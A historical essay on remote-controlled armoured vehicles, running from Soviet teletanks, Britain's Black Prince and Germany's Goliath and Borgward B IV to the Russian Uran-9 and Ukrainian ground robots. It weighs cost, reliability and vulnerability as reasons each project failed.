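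The overhauls were almost as hard to justify. Renewing one group's equipment cost 70,000 rubles, nearly the price of another tank, and the army's communications directorate planned to spend 700,000 rubles on ten overhauls in 1941. Korobkov and Demyanenko wanted to spend that money on new equipment instead. At 30,000 to 40,000 rubles a group, it would have bought 17 to 23 sets.

According to Tank Archives' history, teletanks cost 100 million rubles in total, enough for 1,250 T-26s. The 65 groups account for only about 22 million of this, with 11.4 million spent on the equipment and 10.4 million on 130 tanks. If the total is right, most of the money went on other things, such as repairs and experiments. Soviet engineers had built prototypes on nine vehicles since 1929.

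By 1941 the army had already spent that money. Continuing with new equipment for all 65 groups would have cost between 2 and 2.6 million rubles, at most 3% of that amount.

### Did cost kill the project?

Roblin describes the 1941 report as finding the control system prohibitively expensive. In it, Korobkov and Demyanenko called the old equipment expensive but recommended a replacement at about a fifth of the price. They did cite price as a drawback of the BT-7 version.

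Price may still have helped to stop the orders. The officers did not explain why NII-20 had no orders for 1941, and a commander who had paid for the old equipment could reasonably have doubted a promise that new equipment would be cheaper. But high cost alone seldom ends a military project that works, and the teletank had achieved little.

Poor reliability did more damage, because it had kept the army from developing tactics for teletanks. Without tactics, commanders had little reason to ask for them, so the factory had no orders. Cheaper and more reliable equipment might have changed this.

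Teletanks with better equipment would still have had to cross rough ground. Even Yermakov, who liked the teletanks, complained about potholes. A driver inside the tank can see potholes and deal with them. The proposed television might have helped a remote operator do the same, but nobody had tried it in a moving tank.

Radio interference seems to have mattered less. Power lines caused it, and an enemy could have caused it on purpose. But neither Roblin nor the two officers mention any Finnish jamming, and officials did not cite interference when they later refused to revive the project.

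Popular Science gives a different explanation, that the T-26 was obsolete and its remote-controlled version was doomed along with it. The tank had only 15 millimetres of armour, which Finnish anti-tank guns could penetrate. That was a good reason to stop building teletanks on the T-26, but it does not explain why nobody moved the equipment to a better tank, as the engineers had done when the T-18 went out of production. Besides the proposal for the T-34, there were plans to convert the T-50, a new light tank, but the German invasion interrupted them.

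Stalin's purges also played a part. Vladimir Bekauri, who ran the bureau that developed the early equipment, was executed, which Roblin calls a major setback. But his execution cannot have been decisive, because in 1938–39 the factory delivered another 30 groups and NII-20 developed the BT-7 version.

### The invasion and after

*Teletank* dates the end of the work to the German invasion on 22 June 1941, but Korobkov and Demyanenko's report shows that it had almost stopped months earlier. The invasion ended the chance of a recovery, and the battles that followed were not the kind that teletanks needed.

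Captain Lebedev, who commanded the 51st battalion, still hoped to use the teletanks. In a report of 7 July, translated by Tank Archives, he told Fedorenko that he could field 28 complete groups and that all his tanks were in running order. He proposed using radio control to scout for enemy guns and minefields, block pillboxes, and burn or crush machine-gun nests. He specified that these were jobs for an attack on a defending enemy, but in July 1941 the Red Army was retreating. Shcherbitsky gave the same explanation decades later, saying that war had stopped being positional and become mobile.

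Lebedev's battalion was also short of people and vehicles. It lacked 11 "regulator mechanics", who probably tuned the equipment, as well as a radio technician and a special-equipment technician. It had one fuel truck instead of six and no mobile workshops.

On 2 October 1943, the ministry responsible for NII-20 refused to bring the teletanks back, although the Red Army was attacking again and faced many fortified positions. The retreat was therefore not the only obstacle to using them. In a letter translated by Tank Archives, the ministry cited the poor view and mobility, the lack of continuous aimed fire, and the need for highly qualified specialists to service the machines.

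The ministry cited a shortage of skilled labour and time, not price. Workers had to make and tune most of the components by hand. New, simpler equipment would have taken five or six months to develop and as long again to put into mass production, so the first teletanks would have reached the army between August and October 1944. Lebedev's missing mechanics suggest that the ministry's complaint about a lack of specialists was genuine.

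Later that month Soviet military intelligence passed on agents' reports that Germany was building a radio-controlled tankette, the B-4, with a 300-kilogram charge for destroying bunkers and clearing mines. According to Tank Archives' history, the Soviets were sceptical of the tankette after spending so much on their own teletanks with so little result. The cost of the teletank project did count against remote control, but only after the project had failed for other reasons.

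### Crews instead of radio

The 152nd battalion was destroyed in the summer of 1941. Tank Archives' history places its destruction between Voinitsa and Lutsk, in western Ukraine, while Roblin and Shcherbitsky place it near Rovno, about 70 kilometres further east. The battalion had served in three campaigns but, as far as these accounts show, never used radio control in battle.

That autumn the 51st received orders to use its teletanks as ordinary tanks. The change was easy because Soviet engineers had decided in the early 1930s that the radio equipment should be removable, and the driver's controls were still in place. But the converted teletanks were poor fighting vehicles, each with a short-range flamethrower and only six magazines for its machine gun.

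It is unclear how much fighting the battalion then did. Roblin writes that it went into combat at Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, late in 1941. According to Tank Archives' history, it was stationed there in 1943 with its vehicles preserved, shortly before the army disbanded it that October. Perhaps only some of the tanks went to the front. Four teletanks and six control tanks were still at the Kubinka proving ground in 1945.

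Shcherbitsky recalled in *The Teletank* that his battalion stayed out of the war at first because its equipment was secret. When the Germans approached Moscow, the soldiers removed the equipment, and crews took the T-26s into battle. His tank caught fire, and the crew put it out, but Shcherbitsky was wounded.

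## What was the Black Prince, and why was only one built?

The Black Prince was a Matilda II infantry tank that British engineers fitted with radio control in 1941, the same year Soviet soldiers removed the radio-control equipment from their teletanks. The British dropped a plan to order 60 more because standard Matildas had a different transmission and would have needed conversion. The Black Prince never went into battle, so vulnerability in combat cannot have been the reason it failed.

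### The Queen Bee and Edward

British work on radio control began in the First World War with weapons, including a pilotless aircraft of 1917 meant as a flying bomb. By the 1930s the armed forces were also using radio control for gunnery targets. One was the Queen Bee, a pilotless version of the Tiger Moth, a two-seat training biplane. Monash University's *The 'Aerial Target' and 'Aerial Torpedo' in Britain* gives the number built for the Royal Air Force as 420. The navy converted an old battleship, HMS Centurion, into a radio-controlled target for coastal guns. A tank needs more precise steering than these targets did, because it may end up in a ditch if it is fifty metres off course. An aircraft in open sky or a ship at sea seldom meets an obstacle, and a target that far off course still does its job.

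The army became interested in 1935. According to Yudo and Lister's *The Ghost of Edward* (2014), it asked the Air Ministry that October whether a tank could run up to two miles from its control station. The ministry saw no objection, and the two began a joint project code-named Edward. Their first meeting, on 5 December, set out three jobs for the tank: drawing fire to reveal enemy gun positions, finding minefields by driving into them, and carrying an explosive charge. The operator would control it through a standard army radio. Soviet teletanks drew fire and found minefields in Finland four years later.

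The engineers chose a Light Tank Mk II and decided it needed an automatic gearbox. A company called Freeborn Power Converters had just invented one and tried it on a bus, which had covered 28,000 miles without a fault. The gearbox cost £638, and the Air Ministry spent only another £70 of its first £5,000 grant on Edward, because it was prioritising its own pilotless aircraft. Colonel Giffard Martel wrote several angry letters asking how the army's project was progressing.

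Two further grants brought the ministry's total to £15,080 over three years. For comparison, Fletcher's *Matilda Infantry Tank 1938* gives the cost of the first two Matilda IIs in the 1937 army estimates as £30,000, or about £15,000 each.

At first, Edward's brakes always engaged at full force, and the motors that selected its gears were too weak. Yudo and Lister date these faults to May 1937 but also describe an impressive demonstration that January, so at least one of their dates may be wrong. The engineers later added a smoke screen and made the tank stop after 30 seconds without a signal. Viktor Shcherbitsky remembered the same interval in the Soviet teletanks.

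The stop rule did not help with the next fault. In late 1937 the engineers tried a new army radio, the No. 11 set, to extend the range to 3,000 yards (about 2.7 kilometres). Edward began to drive around by itself and stopped responding to the operator. Certain inputs made the No. 11 set give off excess radiation, which the tank's receiver picked up as commands. The engineers fixed this by linking the No. 11 to an older radio, the No. 9.

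On 1 November 1938 two Edwards ran perfectly for ten minutes, until one threw a track. Six weeks later the Air Ministry received notice to stop work. Yudo and Lister could not explain the decision, but their account suggests that the army no longer saw a use for the tank. When visitors at an earlier demonstration asked where the research could go next, one suggestion was to use Edward as a target for anti-tank gunners. There was also talk of putting the equipment in Matildas for the same purpose, though Yudo and Lister found no record that anyone did so.

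### The Matilda that an American drove

The most detailed description of a radio-controlled Matilda is in *British Experiment in Tank Radio Control*, an article in the American intelligence bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends (18 June 1942). A US observer, accompanied by a British junior officer, watched the tank and then operated it. The article probably describes the Black Prince, though it does not use that name.

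The gearbox is the best clue to what the Black Prince was. According to the Nevington War Museum, the tank was a version of the Matilda IIb, a type that began with the A12E2, one of the two pilot Matildas. The A12E2 was later used to test Freeborn's automatic transmission. The observer's tank changed gear automatically, unlike production Matildas, and the observer wrote that the British had produced only this one experimental model. The link to Freeborn also suggests that the Black Prince took over ideas, and perhaps parts, from the earlier Edward project. The name may refer to that project, since the medieval Black Prince was called Edward, but that is a guess.

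Some modern descriptions give the Black Prince a 6-pounder gun, probably by mistake. The computer game World of Tanks has a "Matilda Black Prince" with a gun of the same designation, the QF 6-pdr Mk. V A, but the game's own reference page, Wargaming's *Matilda Black Prince*, says the real vehicle was unarmed. WoT Record's *Matilda Black Prince*, which lists the game's vehicles, describes a 6-pounder in the turret of the A27, a later cruiser tank. British engineers did put an A27 turret on one Matilda, which is known only from photographs. The game seems to have given that prototype the name of the radio-controlled tank.

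The tank the American drove had no turret because the engineers had removed it to make the equipment easier to reach. It could have carried a gun at another time, but none of the jobs proposed for it required one.

### Three levers and two tones

The operator worked from a truck, though the equipment would also have fitted in another tank. A control box with three levers and a switch sat on top of the radio. The switch set off a smoke candle on the tank, and the lever positions controlled the tank's movement. The observer did not record what each lever did.

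When the operator moved a lever, the radio sent pulses in two tones to a second radio in the tank. That radio worked push buttons, which controlled the engine and the rest of the machinery. The brakes and steering ran on compressed air, as in the teletanks. The tank had two engine speeds and could turn while reversing.

Both radios were No. 19 sets, the standard radio of British tanks. A radio that carries speech can also carry tones, which would explain how the engineers sent commands through these sets. The observer did not describe the code. If each pulse could be in either tone, a sequence of five pulses could distinguish 32 commands. The engineers may have used another code, but even a simple one could have covered everything this tank could do.

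The automatic gearbox made the operator's job easier. Of the eleven driving buttons that Shcherbitsky remembered on the Soviet panel, six were for choosing a gear, and a teletank operator had to judge from hundreds of metres away when the engine was labouring. The British tank chose its gear from its speed and throttle position, so the operator could concentrate on steering. A person still controlled everything else the tank did.

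According to Tactical and Technical Trends, the tank "functioned very well" and had a claimed range of three miles, or 4.8 kilometres. The article adds that watching the tank helped the operator avoid obstacles, but it would have been almost impossible to watch it usefully from three miles away. A Matilda is about 2.6 metres wide, so from behind at that distance it covers less than two minutes of arc, which is close to the limit of normal eyesight, and would have looked like a dot.

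The observer thought that an aeroplane could also control the tank. This might have solved part of the problem. An operator on the ground can barely see a two-metre ditch a kilometre away, but from an aircraft 300 metres up the ditch covers about 113 seconds of arc, nearly twice what normal eyesight needs to see it. However, the aircraft would have had to stay near the tank, within reach of enemy guns, and there is no sign that the British tried it.

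### Jobs for an empty tank

The British had several ideas for using the tank:

- **Drawing fire.** The tank would advance towards the enemy so that hidden anti-tank guns fired at it and revealed their positions. It could also serve as a moving target for practice.
- **Demolition.** It would carry explosives to an obstacle or fortification and blow up there. The observer compared this to the Beetle, a small British demolition vehicle controlled by cable.
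- **Laying smoke.** It would hide other troops as they moved. The experimental tank already had a smoke candle.
- **Laying or clearing mines.** For clearing, it would use a device such as the Snake, a long pipe full of explosives that a tank pushed into a minefield and set off.

Drawing fire seems to be the role that best suited the Matilda, because its armour, up to 78 millimetres thick, might have kept it going after several hits. But the prototype was poorly suited to this role, because the pilot Matildas were made of mild steel, which is softer than armour plate, and enemy gunners might not have wasted shells on a tank with no turret. To draw fire in battle, the army would have needed converted production tanks.

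Demolition made less sense for a vehicle that weighed about 25 tons. A Matilda could have carried a much larger charge than the Beetle, but the army would have lost a tank with each explosion, unless the tank could drop its charge and back away as the Soviet demolition version did.

The army needed to clear mines, and it soon used crewed tanks to do so. About 25 Matilda Scorpions, which beat the ground with chains to set off mines, took part in the Second Battle of El Alamein in October 1942. Their crews had to drive into the minefields, the danger that a radio-controlled tank was supposed to remove.

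### Why the order for 60 fell through

Later accounts, citing Fletcher, usually explain the cancellation by saying that the Black Prince had a Wilson transmission while production Matildas had Rackham clutches, so the 60 tanks would have needed conversion.

A tank turns when one of its tracks runs more slowly than the other. A production Matilda had a Rackham clutch for each track. To turn left, the driver disengaged the left clutch to cut power to that track, and could then brake the track for a tighter turn. The Wilson system used epicyclic gears, in which small gears travel around a central one and stay in mesh. Tightening or releasing a band around part of the mechanism changes how the gears transmit power. The band suits remote control because a piston can work it with a simple push, without a driver's feel for a clutch.

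Production Matildas already had a Wilson gearbox, which also ran on compressed air, so the conversion must have mainly involved the steering. The Nevington War Museum does describe the A12E2 as having a Wilson "gearbox and steering system". If the engineers also wanted the automatic gear changes, they would have had to add them.

A tank with clutch steering could still be driven by radio. Fletcher mentions clutch-and-brake steering as typical of Vickers light tanks, the family to which Edward's Mk II belonged. Unless the engineers had replaced the steering, they had already driven a clutch-steered tank by radio in 1938. They could presumably have designed new pistons and linkages for the Matilda's clutches too, but either that or changing the steering in 60 tanks would have taken time.

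Time and skilled workers were scarce. Coombs (2011), in *British Tank Production, 1934-1945*, finds that British industry gave priority to aircraft, that the army urgently needed large numbers of tanks in the first half of the war, and that factories were short of skilled labour and components. Finding 60 Matildas would have been easy, since factories produced 1,330 in 1942, or 60 in little more than two weeks. However, the army had begun replacing the Matilda with the cheaper Valentine in autumn 1941. Rebuilding the steering of an outgoing tank would have been hard to justify without an urgent use for it.

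In June 1942 the War Office did not seem to have found a use for the Black Prince. The observer called the tank a "toy" and wrote that the War Office would decide whether to use it, and for what, once the engineers had perfected it. This suggests that the plan for 60 tanks came later or was only a proposal when the observer saw the prototype. Edward had also worked well in its last demonstration and then lost its support. In both cases the engineers seem to have had a working machine before the army had a reason to buy it.

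The evidence for this explanation of the cancellation is thin. Fletcher's book belongs to the New Vanguard series of illustrated histories, which Coombs left out of the thesis because it offered limited understanding and lacked references. Fletcher may well have had good sources, since Coombs notes that an earlier pair of Fletcher's books seems to draw on original material at the Tank Museum in Bovington. But the explanation includes neither a date for the cancellation nor a price for the conversion. Cost may have mattered, because converting 60 tanks would have taken money as well as labour. The steering could have been the main reason for the cancellation, or just a convenient one for ending a project that few people in the army wanted.

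## Did cable control work better than radio in the Second World War?

Cable control avoided the interference that had troubled radio-controlled tanks and used much simpler equipment, but it made little difference in battle. The German Goliaths were small tracked vehicles that carried explosives and trailed a control cable. Most of those used at Kursk in July 1943 never reached their targets. The Borgward B IV, a larger, radio-controlled German vehicle, did somewhat better there but still achieved little for its losses. Much of what went wrong was unrelated to how the vehicles were controlled, whether by cable or radio.

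### What a wire changes

A radio receiver can pick up stray signals, as the operators of the teletanks and of the British tank Edward found, whereas a cable carries commands only from the control box at its other end. An enemy cannot jam a cable from a distance or send false commands without getting hold of the wire.

The equipment was also very different. Lone Sentry's *Radio-Controlled Demolition Vehicle*, an entry from an American ordnance catalogue of April 1945, describes how the B IV received commands. The operator's transmitter sent audio tones on a carrier wave of 24 to 25 megahertz. A receiver with five vacuum tubes recovered the tones, and a filter unit with another six tubes operated relays. The steering brakes were hydraulic. To power the tubes, a small converter produced 200 volts from a 12-volt battery.

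The Goliath's controls needed little more than a wire and some switches. According to Lone Sentry's *Goliath*, the petrol-engined model had an electromagnetic clutch between the engine and each track. To turn left, the operator broke the circuit to the left clutch, which cut the power to that track. The electric model had a separate motor for each track, so the operator could turn it by switching one motor off.

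In exchange, the operator had to accept a range limited by the cable's length and a wire that anyone nearby could cut, as operators of fibre-optic drones do today. The Goliath unwound its cable from a drum at its back as it moved, so the cable lay still on the ground. If the drum had stayed with the operator, the vehicle would have had to drag hundreds of metres of cable over rubble and tree stumps.

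But every detour used up cable. The Intelligence Bulletin's *Remote-Controlled Demolition Vehicles* (1944), an American guide for soldiers, says the Germans probably preferred to zigzag towards the target, which would have made the vehicle harder to hit. If each leg of the zigzag ran at 45 degrees to the direct line, a 650-metre cable would reach only about 460 metres towards the target (650 × cos 45°).

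### The Goliath

The idea for the Goliath came from France. Jack McCall, a former US Army ordnance officer, writes on HistoryNet that in 1940 the French threw a small demolition vehicle designed by Adolphe Kégresse into the Seine to keep it from the Germans, but the Germans found it. The German army asked the carmaker Borgward for a similar vehicle, and engineer units began to receive the Goliath in spring 1942.

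The first model was about 1.5 metres long and 56 centimetres high, carried 60 kilograms of explosives and cost 3,000 Reichsmarks. Its two electric motors were expensive and its batteries ran down quickly, so later models used a cheaper petrol engine. The largest carried about 100 kilograms of explosives. McCall gives the total built as 7,579, and another common figure is 7,564.

The cable was about 650 metres long and had three cores. According to a shorter HistoryNet article, two were for steering and one for detonation. But in the U.S. War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945), the firing circuit runs through the two outer cores, so at least one core probably did both jobs. None carried a picture or any other information back to the operator.

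Soldiers brought the Goliath to the front on a two-wheeled trailer. McCall writes that preparing one took five or six men and attracted enemy fire. The operator then steered it from the control box, watching both the vehicle and the target, and threw a switch to set off the charge, which also destroyed the Goliath.

American estimates of the Goliath's speed ranged from a fast walk to 12 miles an hour. At 6 km/h, it needed six and a half minutes to run out its full 650-metre cable, and the enemy could shoot at it all the way. The operator could probably see it on open ground, because at that distance it would still be about three minutes of arc high. Judging how far it was from a bunker would have been much harder, as it was for teletank operators.

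### How soldiers stopped it

In March 1945 the US War Department called Germany's remote-controlled demolition vehicles "unsuccessful in action" and wrote that small-arms fire had usually stopped them. The Goliath's sloping front plates were 9 millimetres thick, but the rest of the hull was mild steel about 1.5 millimetres thick, which a rifle bullet could go through.

Soviet commanders had given similar advice in August 1943. An intelligence report from the Bryansk Front, translated in Tank Archives' *Goliath Intel* (2020), lists six ways to stop the vehicle, with cutting the wire fourth, after artillery, anti-tank rifles, and small arms with any type of ammunition. An artillery order issued ten days later, in Tank Archives' *Goliath Demolition Vehicle* (2023), recommends ordinary bullets at any effective range and mentions the cable only as an extra task for soldiers with grenades and petrol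 bombs. Both documents forbid tank crews to drive over a Goliath because the explosion could destroy the tank.

These instructions don't show how often each method worked. But putting shooting first makes sense, because a soldier could fire from a trench, while cutting the wire meant getting behind the vehicle, towards the Germans who had sent it. Some soldiers may not have known there was a wire. A US Army photograph taken at Anzio in April 1944, *US serviceman Sacks with German goliath tracked mine in Italy*, has a caption correcting the "popular belief" that the vehicle was radio-controlled.

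Polish fighters cut the cables during the Warsaw Uprising of August to October 1944. McCall describes people crawling through the ruins with wire cutters or axes. Cutting the cable broke the circuits to both clutches, which should have stopped a petrol-engined Goliath at once, and the operator could no longer set off the charge. The Poles also attacked the vehicles with guns, grenades and petrol bombs. In front of important positions they built barricades of scrap and paving, which the Goliath could not cross because its hull was only 11 to 13 centimetres off the ground. Polish and German sources suggest that German crews sometimes forced civilians to walk in front of the vehicles as human shields.

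Even so, the Goliath was probably more effective in Warsaw than anywhere else. Polish sources report that the Germans used about 92 Goliaths in at least 56 attacks, and that Goliaths and B IVs destroyed or badly damaged several landmarks, including St John's Cathedral. Buildings were easy targets even for an operator who had trouble judging distance. But piecemeal attacks were ineffective, according to a history of the German B IV battalion in Warsaw quoted by McCall. The Germans had to concentrate tanks, guns and dive-bombers on each objective and send soldiers ahead to clear the streets for the demolition vehicles.

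### The Borgward B IV

If the cable had been the Goliath's main weakness, a similar vehicle with radio control should have done much better. The closest comparison is the B IV, which was almost certainly the "B-4" that Soviet intelligence described in October 1943.

| | Goliath | Borgward B IV |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Cable, about 650 metres | Radio |
| Weight | About 370 kilograms | About 3.5 to 4 tonnes |
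| Explosives | 60 to 100 kilograms | About 450 kilograms |
| Number built | About 7,500 | 1,181 |
| How it approached the target | On a trailer, then by remote control | With a driver inside, then by remote control |
| After the attack | Destroyed | Could drop its charge and return |

A driver took the B IV close to the enemy, climbed out and tried to get back to safety. The US War Department believed that the driver then steered it with a portable transmitter, but German reports from Kursk refer to control tanks, and McCall also describes an operator in a tank or assault gun. An order of January 1943 gave each company 36 B IVs and 10 control vehicles, according to *Schwere Ladungsträger B-IV Sd.Kfz.301*, a reference page based on a book by the tank historians Jentz and Doyle. The Red Army, by contrast, had needed one control tank for every teletank.

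Three B IV companies took part in the German attack on the northern side of the Kursk salient on 5 July 1943. *Mine and Countermine Operations in the Battle of Kursk* (Remson and Anderson, 2000), a study for the US Army, describes how they cleared mines. An operator drove a B IV into the minefield and blew up the vehicle, which set off all the mines within 40 to 50 yards. A second B IV then drove into the gap and extended it. The Germans estimated that clearing one path through a typical Soviet minefield would take up to four vehicles. The B IV could drop its charge and return, but with this method each explosion destroyed the vehicle.

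The 314th company used 12 radio-controlled B IVs to clear three lanes, and its control tanks drove through them without damage from mines. The attack then stalled. Engineers who were supposed to follow could not advance through the Soviet artillery fire. The crews of the Ferdinands, heavy tank destroyers that were also meant to follow, could not find the unmarked lanes among the shell craters and thick grass. Mines caused most of the losses in one battalion, which started the day with 49 Ferdinands and had 12 in working order when it reached its objective at 5 p.m.

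The 313th company did worse, losing four B IVs in a German minefield that it didn't know about. Artillery blew up one more and set two on fire before they could attack. The company used another four to clear a single lane. The 312th found its lanes already cleared by hand, so it sent about 20 B IVs against anti-tank guns, bunkers and other positions, and destroyed one T-34 tank.

Remson and Anderson rate only the 314th as moderately successful at clearing mines, but McCall writes that B IVs "successfully eliminated" minefields and bunkers at Kursk. The B IVs did clear some, but the Ferdinands' losses show how little this helped the attack. The German reports that Remson and Anderson quote list artillery, mines and the unmarked lanes as causes, and do not mention jamming or radio failure.

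Goliaths supported the same offensive further east. Remson and Anderson, citing an earlier history of the battle, report that Goliaths had a striking effect when they reached their targets, but most never reached them. They found no sign that the Germans systematically used either vehicle against minefields later in the offensive. Engineers went back to clearing mines by hand.

The B IV was better protected than the Goliath, and its better-armoured versions had up to 13 millimetres of steel on their sides. The War Department's remark about small arms therefore probably applies more to the Goliath, although early B IVs had armour only at the front. Anti-tank rifles and artillery could stop either vehicle. The B IV was also much larger and so easier to hit, and its operator still had to watch it from a distance.

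### Britain's Beetle

Britain's cable-controlled vehicle was the Mobile Land Mine, originally called the Beetle. Metropolitan-Vickers, an engineering company, designed it in 1940 with two electric motors. After a successful demonstration in August 1941, the army ordered 50 for trials.

In 1942 the Commander-in-Chief, Home Forces, who was responsible for defending Britain against invasion, reported that there was no requirement for the vehicle. It was slow and underpowered, its motors overheated, and it could not cross typical battlefield terrain. Engineers waterproofed one and fitted it with floats for use against landing craft, but the General Staff rejected the project in 1944.

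The Mobile Land Mine never went into battle, so no enemy could have cut its cable. Cost does not appear among the reasons for rejecting it. Like the Black Prince, it performed well in a demonstration before the army had a clear use for it. But it also had serious mechanical faults, which a different control link would not have fixed.

### Six tankettes at Sevastopol

The Soviet Union also tried cable control. In *Russia Went All-In On Flamethrowing Teletanks To Win The Winter War*, Roblin writes that an engineer filled six T-27 tankettes (small tracked vehicles that normally had a crew) with explosives to defend Sevastopol in 1942. Two hit their targets, two blew up after machine-gun fire cut their cables, and anti-tank fire destroyed the other two. Roblin gives no source for these numbers.

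A German document of 8 July 1942 is better evidence, though it confirms only part of the story. Tank Archives' *Kazantsev's Tankettes* (2014) translates an extract from the orders of the 339th Infantry Division, based on what Soviet prisoners had told the Germans. The extract describes "land torpedoes" used against Army Group South. Three cables, up to 5 kilometres long, connected each torpedo to a dug-in BT tank, which powered it and could control two of them. Sevastopol was in Army Group South's area and fell in early July, so the vehicles could have fought there, but the extract doesn't mention the city or say how many were used.

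The document also casts doubt on the type of vehicle. A T-27 had its own petrol engine and would not have needed power from a BT unless someone had replaced that engine with an electric motor. All Andorra's *A Soviet self-propelled electro tracked mine-torpedo (ЭТ 1-627) from 1941* describes a better match, an electric vehicle on a wooden frame with two wires for control and detonation and a third for power from an escort tank. The prisoners' estimates of length, from 1.5 to 3.5 metres, are too vague to identify the vehicle.

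According to the prisoners, a vehicle exploded seven and a half minutes after its cables were torn, which agrees with Roblin's account of the two that blew up. A control tank could regain contact with a stopped teletank by driving closer, but an operator could not restore a cut cable without sending someone to repair it. Blowing up the vehicle kept it out of enemy hands but endangered anyone nearby. The prisoners called the weapon unsatisfactory and said that Soviet soldiers had suffered losses while clearing vehicles that got stuck or failed to explode.

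If Roblin's numbers are right, cut cables and anti-tank fire each stopped two of the six vehicles. That sample is too small to show which was the greater danger.

### Cost and vulnerability

The common explanation that remote-controlled tanks failed because they were expensive and vulnerable fits the Goliath better than the teletank or the Black Prince. Unreliable equipment and the operator's poor view hampered the teletanks more, and the Black Prince was never used in combat.

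Cost mattered more for the Goliath because each one could be used only once. If, for example, one in four electric Goliaths reached its target, each hit would have cost 12,000 Reichsmarks in vehicles alone, four times the price of one Goliath. Thicker armour might have let more get through, but it would have made each one heavier and more expensive.

Vulnerability is still a better-supported explanation than price. According to both American and Soviet documents, ordinary small arms could stop a Goliath. The enemy could also stop one by cutting its cable. Despite the price, Germany kept building Goliaths until 1944, long after most of those used at Kursk had failed.

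## Did remote control of armed vehicles succeed later?

Remote control did succeed later, but mostly at jobs that the designers of the teletank and the Goliath had barely considered. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots at the front in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Attacks by remote-controlled vehicles are still much less dependable. The wartime machines were built before anyone could give the operator a good view. They also depended on a link that terrain or an enemy could break. That weakness has lasted, and it is now a leading reason for building vehicles that can continue without an operator.

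### What changed

The biggest change was video from the vehicle. A teletank's operator sent about 2 bits a second and got nothing back. Compressed video good enough to drive by needs roughly 2 million bits a second in the opposite direction. Digital radios can carry that, and they also attach an error check to each message, so a receiver can discard noise that might have triggered a command in an older set.

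A camera on the vehicle makes a ditch far easier to see. From a camera 1 metre above the ground and 20 metres away, a ditch 2 metres wide covers about 940 seconds of arc, more than a thousand times as much as it does for an operator a kilometre behind. But if the picture has 1,000 lines and covers 60 degrees from top to bottom, the ditch is only about four lines high, which an operator can see but can also miss.

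Satellite links let an operator control a vehicle from more than a few kilometres away, though the operator then depends on whoever runs the satellites. Mobile phones and hobby drones made cameras, batteries and small computers cheap, whereas the radio equipment for one telemechanical group had cost more than its two tanks. Satellite positioning and laser scanners let a vehicle locate itself and steer itself along a route.

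### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a Russian tracked vehicle the size of a small tank, built for reconnaissance and fire support. Despite its modern technology, it showed flaws when Russia tried it in combat in Syria. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at an institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018.

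Many of the faults resemble the teletank's:

| | Teletank | Uran-9 in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Control distance | 500 to 1,500 metres | 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, instead of about 2,800 |
| Operator's view | From the control tank, with no picture from the teletank | From sensors on the vehicle, which were useless when it moved |
| Weapons | The operator could rarely aim them | Useless on the move, and slow to respond to commands to fire |
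| Loss of control | Engineers expected it and made the tank stop after 30 seconds | 17 losses of up to a minute and 2 of up to an hour and a half |
| Mechanical trouble | Poor mobility over rough ground | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs |

The Uran-9 had a shorter working range than the teletanks of the 1930s. The comparison is a little unfair because the teletanks' figures are for more open ground, where fewer hills and buildings block radio signals. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that the Uran-9's short range is likely to expose its control vehicle to enemy fire, a danger that Soviet control tank crews also faced.

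It is harder to judge how serious the losses of control were. Task & Purpose, a military news site that took its figures from Defence Blog, found it unclear what "loss of control" meant. If the vehicle kept moving at, say, 10 km/h, it would cover 167 metres in a minute with nobody steering it. But Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) mentions earlier reports that the Uran-9's systems shut down when it went beyond 300 to 500 metres, which suggests that it stopped. If so, the two long losses could have left it standing in a combat zone for up to three hours in total.

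The Uran-9's sensor problem was new. Its operator had the view that teletank crews lacked, but without stabilisation that view was useless while the vehicle was moving. Stabilised gun sights had existed for decades, so this was a fault in the Uran-9 rather than a limit of remote control.

The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, called Anisimov's account a "candid admission". Most of the reports repeat that one account, so they don't confirm each other, but a researcher employed by the ministry had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a Russian vehicle. Overt Defense also quotes an unnamed analyst, whom it links to BAE, as expecting that ground vehicles would not be ready for such complex tasks for another 10 to 15 years, or until between 2029 and 2034.

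### Ground robots in Ukraine

By 2026 ground robots had become routine in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August, including supply, evacuation and combat. The ministry's 203,000 missions, which cover only supply and evacuation, average more than 18,000 a month. These are the Ukrainian side's own figures, published by a government-supported outlet, and a "mission" could be a short trip. Even half as many missions would far exceed anything the Red Army attempted with its 65 telemechanical groups.

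Supply runs suit remote control because the operator doesn't have to aim or judge the distance to a bunker, and can use the same route many times. Sending soldiers instead is also very dangerous. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) mentions a soldier who walked for days under drone surveillance to fetch ammunition. If a robot is hit on the same journey, the unit loses a machine and its load rather than a soldier.

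The article's main story more closely resembles the use of the wartime vehicles. A Ukrainian battalion commander said troops had packed an old BTR, a wheeled armoured personnel carrier, with explosives and driven it into Russian lines by remote control. The Soviet demolition version of the T-26 and the German B IV had the same purpose. The account comes from the unit that carried out the attack, so it is better evidence that the vehicle arrived than of the damage it did.

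Robots have also attacked in groups. In autumn 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, without any soldiers, at Russian positions near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. Some carried automatic grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were designed to blow themselves up, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe (2026) argues in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the defeat will matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed.

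Axe argues that losing 28 machines is acceptable if they are cheap and no soldier dies, whereas teletanks were expensive. But a failed attack leaves the enemy in place, and building more robots helps only if some eventually get through. The details of the attack come from Russian sources, who had reason to stress its failure.

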